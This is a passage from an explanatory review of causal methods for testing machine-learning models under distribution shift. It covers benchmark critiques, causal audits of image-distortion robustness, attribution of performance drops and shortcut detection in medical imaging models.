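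*Coloured MNIST*, a standard dataset of handwritten digits with artificially added colours, is of this second kind. Colour predicts the label well in two environments, but the correlation is reversed in a third. According to *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022), the baseline methods kept high accuracy in the first two environments but did poorly in the third. Adding another environment with a reversed correlation made the gap between typical and worst accuracy much smaller, because the methods could then learn during training that colour was unreliable.

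The ICLR 2026 abstract of *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* goes further and attributes the success of ordinary training on these benchmarks to misspecified datasets. This risks circularity, because researchers who accept only benchmarks on which ordinary training fails will find that ordinary training fails. The check identifies data that can test a method for avoiding spurious correlations. It does not show that the shifts needed for such a test are common in practice, and a benchmark without them may accurately represent the population changes that most systems face.

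A later study, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), gives some reason to think that harmful shifts are more common than averages over whole populations suggest. The researchers searched the test sets of widely used benchmarks for groups of examples on which models with higher accuracy in training conditions had lower accuracy in the new ones. They found such groups, some of which made up more than half of the test set. Since the method looks for examples with this property, finding a few would mean little, but the groups are large and their members share recognisable features, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

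Nastl and Hardt's main results are averages of this kind, so they don't show whether using all the features harmed some group of New Englanders or Medicare patients while helping the rest.

### What a fair test would require

The 16 tasks are good evidence against trying to make a model robust by restricting it to the causes one can name. Developers who do this with ordinary survey or hospital data will probably lose accuracy in both old and new populations. The result also counts against calling causal models inherently robust.

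Nastl and Hardt's comparison is much weaker evidence about definitions based on stability under stated changes, such as that of Subbaswamy and colleagues, which can keep an effect of the target as a feature if the arrow from the target to that effect is stable. Nastl and Hardt did not have a causal graph for each task that marked which mechanisms might change. They compared sets of features, so they did not test methods that use the graph to adjust for, say, a prescribing policy.

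A fair test of the claim about causal parents would need data that record those parents or good proxies for them. Researchers would have to classify the features before seeing any results, and they would need labels from the new environments to check that the target's relation to all the parents together had stayed the same. Some of the target's relations to other features would have to weaken substantially or reverse. Because the claim concerns the worst case, the test should cover many new environments and report the worst result, along with results for subgroups.

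Causal parents should perform best in such a test, since the theorem nearly guarantees it. How often real population changes meet the theorem's conditions remains an open empirical question. Results from the 16 tasks suggest that they don't often do so, but researchers chose these tasks largely because they had available data and ready-made environments, so they aren't a random sample of the settings where people use such models.

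Nastl and Hardt name two cases where causal methods might show an advantage. One involves intensive care records from a hospital that replaced its clinical information system in 2008. Models trained on raw measurements from 2001 and 2002 did much worse after the change, while models that used groups of measurements defined by experts continued to perform well. The groups combined different records of the same physiological quantity, so the success of these models may owe more to consistent measurement than to causal direction.

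In 1997, Cooper and colleagues used records from 78 hospitals to build a model of the risk of dying from pneumonia, so that doctors could identify patients who could safely stay at home. Patients with asthma appeared to be at low risk because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved many of them. Tests at any number of other hospitals with the same policy would have confirmed this pattern, and the model would have failed only when doctors used it to send patients with asthma home.

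Restricting the model to causal features would not have prevented this failure, because asthma does affect the risk of death, partly through the treatment it leads to. To prevent it, the developers would have needed to know that this effect ran through intensive care and that their system would change who received it. A benchmark made only from hospital records can't reveal this problem, because it contains no patients with asthma who were sent home on the model's advice.

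## Audits of finished models

An auditor measures how a trained model's performance depends on the conditions of use, without changing the model. Under a causal definition of robustness, this means measuring how much performance would change if someone altered one condition and let everything else respond. Auditors can rarely run that experiment because they usually receive existing images. Drenkow and colleagues therefore estimate its result from images taken under ordinary, mixed conditions.

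### Measuring the effect of one condition

Their example is a camera in dim light. The photographer can lengthen the exposure, which blurs moving objects, widen the aperture, which puts more of the scene out of focus, or raise the ISO setting, which makes the image noisier. Photographs from dark places often have several of these faults at once. The audit has four steps:

1. Draw a causal graph of the factors that affect images in the deployment setting, such as lighting, exposure, aperture and ISO.
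2. Add a performance measure M to the graph, as an effect of the true label and the model's prediction.
3. Work out from the graph which other factors to adjust for when studying a factor V.
4. Estimate the average causal effect of V on M, which is E[M given do(V = v′)] − E[M given do(V = v)].

When M is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, this effect is the change in accuracy if every image had V set to v′ instead of v. The model counts as robust to V if the effect is close to zero.

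The third step matters because lighting influences both exposure and ISO. Suppose that half of a camera's photographs are from the daytime and half from the night, and that the camera uses a high ISO for 10% of the daytime photographs and 90% of the others. A model's accuracy is as follows:

| | Low ISO | High ISO |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 90% | 85% |
| Night | 70% | 65% |

A high ISO lowers the model's accuracy by five percentage points at any time of day. Across all images, however, accuracy is 67% at high ISO and 88% at low ISO, a gap of 21 points, because most high-ISO images are taken at night. Night photographs are harder, partly because the camera also lengthens the exposure. Giving day and night equal weight at each ISO setting changes the accuracies to 75% at high ISO and 80% at low ISO, which recovers the true five-point effect. If exposure also directly influences the choice of ISO,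 the auditor has to adjust for exposure too.

An auditor who wants to measure the full effect of night should not adjust for ISO, because the camera raises the ISO when it gets dark. Accuracy falls 24 points, from 89.5% by day to 65.5% at night. The same model would lose only 20 points with a camera that always used a low ISO, so the effect depends on the camera as well as the model.

The example also shows two limits of such an audit. If nobody had recorded the lighting, the auditor would see only the misleading 21-point gap, and nothing in the data would reveal the error. If the camera never used a low ISO at night, the data would contain no images showing how the model handles that combination. Drenkow and colleagues train a random forest to predict from the recorded factors whether the model will be right, but it could only extrapolate to a missing combination.

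An average effect near zero can also hide failures. If a longer exposure helps with dark scenes as much as it hurts with bright ones, its average effect is zero, even though the model is sensitive to exposure in both.

### Distortions alone and in combination

The conventional test, common corruptions, applies 15 distortions one at a time, each at five levels of severity. It treats blur and noise as unrelated, although dim light can cause both.

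To see how much this matters, Drenkow and colleagues generated ten random graphs, each with five distortions that could influence one another. They used each graph to distort 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, and tested three neural networks on the results. Because they controlled the distortions, they could intervene on one at a time and measure its true effect. The figures below are the changes in the accuracy of one network, ResNet50, in percentage points, when a distortion goes from absent to mild:

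| Distortion | Alone | In the first graph | In the second graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | −29.1 | −7.0 | −12.4 |
| Contrast | −14.1 | Not included | −27.2 |
| Pixelation | −12.8 | −5.3 | −3.9 |
| Gaussian blur | −10.6 | −7.0 | −4.8 |

Impulse noise did about twice as much damage as a contrast change when applied alone, but less than half as much as a contrast change in the second graph. An added distortion may do less harm to an image that is already poor, because the network has less accuracy left to lose, but it may do more harm if it also causes other distortions, as night leads to a high ISO.

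Average accuracy can hide such differences. On images from the second graph, ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B had accuracies of 53.4% and 55.8%, but pixelation lowered ConvNeXt-B's accuracy by only 2.4 percentage points and Swin-B's by 8.3.

The audit method estimated these effects well from the mixed images alone. Its average error was between 0.76 and 0.91 points for the three networks, while a typical effect was about five points.

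Drenkow and colleagues then gave the method wrong graphs. Removing up to four arrows increased the average error by about 0.4 points, and adding up to four increased it by at most 0.04. The largest average increase for any one graph was 1.6 points. They conclude that the method tolerates a few mistakes.

This result is limited evidence that the method tolerates errors in the causal graph. The random graphs averaged about five arrows among the distortions, so removing four often left the method with little to adjust for. Since the estimates hardly got worse, the distortions were probably not strongly confounded. By contrast, omitting just the arrow from lighting to ISO in the camera example changes the estimate from five points to 21. The tests also never hid a factor, so they provide no evidence about unrecorded causes.

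In another experiment, the researchers used 3D software to render simple scenes, with lighting, exposure, aperture and noise linked as in a real camera. They audited six methods for separating a picture into objects and scored them by how well the predicted outlines overlapped the true ones. GNM scored 57.8 and SPAIR 57.5, but the estimated effect of lighting was 12.7 for GNM and only 3.1 for SPAIR. IODINE was also fairly insensitive to lighting (2.7) but scored only 42.9, so a buyer would need to see both a method's score and its sensitivity to lighting.

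These rankings may be fragile. In Drenkow and colleagues' preprint, a method called SPACE was one of the two best and was more robust than SPAIR, but in the published version it scores 36.1, with a lighting effect of 12.4. The preprint also includes three methods for tracking motion in video. Their estimated effects were nearly identical, so the audit did not help choose among them.

All of these tests used simulated conditions, because public image collections seldom include the camera settings that the method needs.

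### Comparing a classifier with a causal estimate

The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University has built AI Robustness (AIR), a tool that compares the effect a classifier attributes to a variable with an estimate of that variable's real effect on the outcome. *Using end-to-end Causal Inference to Assess AI/ML Classifier Health* (Testa, 2024) describes how it works. The user supplies data, usually the classifier's own training data, and a ranking of which variables could influence which others. An algorithm proposes a causal graph, and the tool finds two sets of variables to adjust for. Adjusting for each set gives a confidence interval for the real effect. A classifier passes if its predicted effect lies inside both intervals, and has "significant bias" if its predicted effect lies outside both.

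In Testa's example, a military unit uses a classifier to predict whether a drone will bring back images, depending on which of two bases it starts from. According to its predictions, the base made little difference, which put the classifier outside both intervals. The tool flagged the data on the sensitivity of the region and the urgency of the mission for checking.

AIR would also flag the classifier that reads the scanner's mark. The probability of pneumonia is 48 percentage points higher for marked images, but stamping a mark on an image has no effect on the patient. The warning would help any hospital that might move its scanners. But a classifier can fail this comparison and still predict well. If the drone classifier already has the distance to the target as an input, and that distance depends on the base, it may correctly give the base itself little weight.

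According to Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI Tool Helps Federal Agencies Detect AI Bias and Build Trust*, AIR shows whether patterns in the data reflect cause and effect, but only if its causal graph is correct. The tool is free and open source, and in September 2025 the Software Engineering Institute was looking for partners in the US Department of Defense to try it.

### Explaining a fall in performance

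When a model performs worse in a new place, an auditor needs to find out why. In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) divide the drop in performance among the mechanisms in the causal graph. They reweight the original data to estimate how the model would perform if only some of the mechanisms had changed. The drop due to one mechanism can depend on which others have already changed, so they average it over every possible order of changes. This average is the Shapley value from game theory.

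Suppose the classifier that reads the mark moves to a hospital that spreads its scanners evenly and has pneumonia rates of 65% in the emergency ward and 35% elsewhere. Its accuracy falls from 74% to 50%. If the scanner placement changes first, accuracy falls by 24 points, and changing the disease rates then has no further effect. In the opposite order, each change lowers accuracy by 12 points. Averaged over the two orders, the scanners account for 18 points of the loss and the disease rates for 6.

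A change with a share of zero can still be harmful on its own. If the new hospital had swapped both its scanners and its disease rates between the wards, accuracy would still be 74%, and each change would have a share of zero. Either change alone would reduce accuracy to 26%.

The method requires a known causal graph with every variable recorded, and the new data must resemble cases in the old data. The graph is necessary because the same rise in error can have different explanations. Zhang and colleagues give a linear example in which the error rises by the same amount whether the input causes the target and the input's average has changed, or the target causes the input and the target's average has changed.

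The researchers tested the method on a model that predicted deaths in intensive care, trained on patients from the US Midwest and used in the South. To plant a known cause of error, they removed many older patients from the training data. The method attributed 29.5% of the increase in error to age, and adding older patients to the training data then reduced the gap between the regions by 36.6%. This confirms that the method can find a planted cause, but the true shares of the other causes are unknown.

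*Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) applied the approach to models that outline multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans. When a different expert had drawn the test outlines, the method attributed an average performance loss of 7.4% to the change of expert and 1.6% to the images. When the scans came from a new centre, it attributed 6.5% to the images and 2.6% to the outlines. This pattern is as expected, but the study had only 53 patients, and the standard deviation was larger than the average for all four figures.

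These methods need correct labels from the new setting, which may arrive late or never. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, show how estimates made without labels can go wrong. Their example is a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. If recorded activity falls, customers may be losing interest, or a software fault may have replaced their activity with zeros. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall:

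| What really changed | Estimate assuming no change in score | Estimate assuming customers changed | Estimate assuming records changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked only when its assumption was right. When both things changed, an auditor would have done better to assume that the score had not changed. Leest and colleagues propose logging the steps that produce the data, so that auditors know which records are faulty and can reproduce both changes on older labelled data. This generally improved the estimates in tests on real datasets with simulated faults.

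Carvalho, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning*, propose a measure called posterior agreement, which needs neither labels nor a causal graph. They designed it for covariate shift and found that it distinguished between models better than accuracy did. But no measure based only on images and predictions could detect the failure in hospital A, where the scanners are mainly in the ordinary wards. The mark appears on half of the images there, as in the original hospital, and the classifier flags the same share of patients. Its accuracy has dropped to 26%, but measuring that drop requires the patients' diagnoses.

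Overall performance may also hide a decline in one subgroup. The method in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) first tests whether any subgroup has had a large decline, then whether a proposed shift explains it.

### Searching for the worst subpopulation

An auditor can also look for likely failures before a model is used in a new setting. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020) do this with a single dataset in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*. The auditor chooses which variables' distributions may change, which must stay fixed, and what fraction of the patients to select. The method then finds the selection on which the model performs worst.

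In the ward example, suppose the auditor fixes the mix of wards, lets the mark vary and asks for the worst tenth of patients. The method selects emergency patients without the mark and other patients with it, and the classifier is right for 20% of them. A hospital could produce this pattern by moving every portable scanner from the emergency ward to the other wards.

If the auditor instead fixes both the ward and the diagnosis, the worst tenth consists of healthy patients with the mark and sick patients without it. The model's accuracy on these patients is zero, but no plausible arrangement of scanners would produce this pattern. The causal graph helps the auditor avoid this mistake because it has no arrow from the disease to the mark. Subbaswamy and colleagues state that the result describes a real change of practice only if the fixed variables account for the confounding.

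The method was tested on a model that diagnoses sepsis. How often doctors ordered a laboratory test could vary, while demographics and disease stayed fixed. Doctors ordered the test for 11% of patients at the original hospital and 23% at a second one. In the original data, the worst-case 39% of patients for the model also had an ordering rate of 23%, and the model's accuracy on them was close to its accuracy at the second hospital.

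This is a rare check of an audit against a real move between hospitals, though the hospitals were in the same network and had similar patients. Accuracy is also a weak measure for this task, since a model that never diagnosed sepsis would be right almost 98% of the time.

The method cannot evaluate a model under conditions that are absent from the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that emergency department records can't show how a model would perform in intensive care, because some events in intensive care never happen in an emergency department.

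Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, object that it is hard to choose a sensible fraction of patients. In their example of laboratory testing, the worst 20% corresponds to a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. They instead limit how much a named mechanism can change, for example by adding at most 1 to the log-odds of ordering a test. Adding 1 would raise an ordering rate of 11% to about 25%, an increase slightly larger than the difference between the two hospitals in the sepsis study. The auditor still has to choose the limit, but can base it on differences between real hospitals.

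### Shortcuts in medical models

Medical auditors often start by suspecting that a model has learned a shortcut. An influential early case concerned systems for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks as the developers of such systems did, with positive images from one collection and negative images from another. The networks could therefore use any difference between the collections to predict the disease. They lost half of their predictive performance on images from elsewhere.

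To find out what the networks were using, the researchers swapped the markers that label the left or right side of the body between positive and negative images. A marker typical of positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and swapping markers had a larger effect than swapping random patches of the same size. This direct intervention on the image needs no adjustment for confounders because the rest of the picture stays the same.

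DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing at a new hospital can miss shortcuts. Their networks relied on how patients were positioned, which carried over from one dataset to the other. A model may therefore avoid the sort of drop in performance that Zech and colleagues found at new hospitals, even if it does not recognise the disease.

Later work offers several ways to search for shortcuts, each with its own limitations. G-AUDIT, the method in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025), examines a dataset before anyone trains a model on it. It plots how easily each recorded attribute can be detected in the images against how useful the attribute is for predicting the label. An attribute that scores high on both is a likely shortcut, but a particular model may not use it, and the plot leaves out unrecorded attributes.

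In 2023, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* described networks that each detect one kind of shortcut. These networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images in a popular COVID-19 dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. DeGrave and colleagues had taken the positive images in their second training set from one of those three, BIMCV, and the negative images from another Spanish collection. Networks trained on that set also did poorly on outside data. A dataset can pass tests for two shortcuts and still contain others, and combining it with another source can introduce new ones.

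Another approach is to hide part of an image. *Mask of Truth* (2025) found that networks could still make some diagnoses from chest X-rays when the relevant regions were hidden, which is strong evidence of shortcuts. The same test showed no sign of a shortcut in detecting glaucoma from photographs of the eye. But a shortcut may lie in the region a doctor would examine, and then neither masking nor a heatmap of important pixels can separate it from the disease.

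Chest drains, which doctors use to treat a collapsed lung, illustrate the difficulty. *ShortKit-ML* lists them among the documented shortcuts for detecting that condition. A model that recognises the drain finds patients who are already receiving treatment and may miss the others. The drain overlaps the chest in the image, so an auditor would have to remove it without changing the lung. *RoentMod*, a 2026 system that generates modified chest X-rays, makes such tests more practical, but the result is informative only if the software changes nothing else that the model might use.
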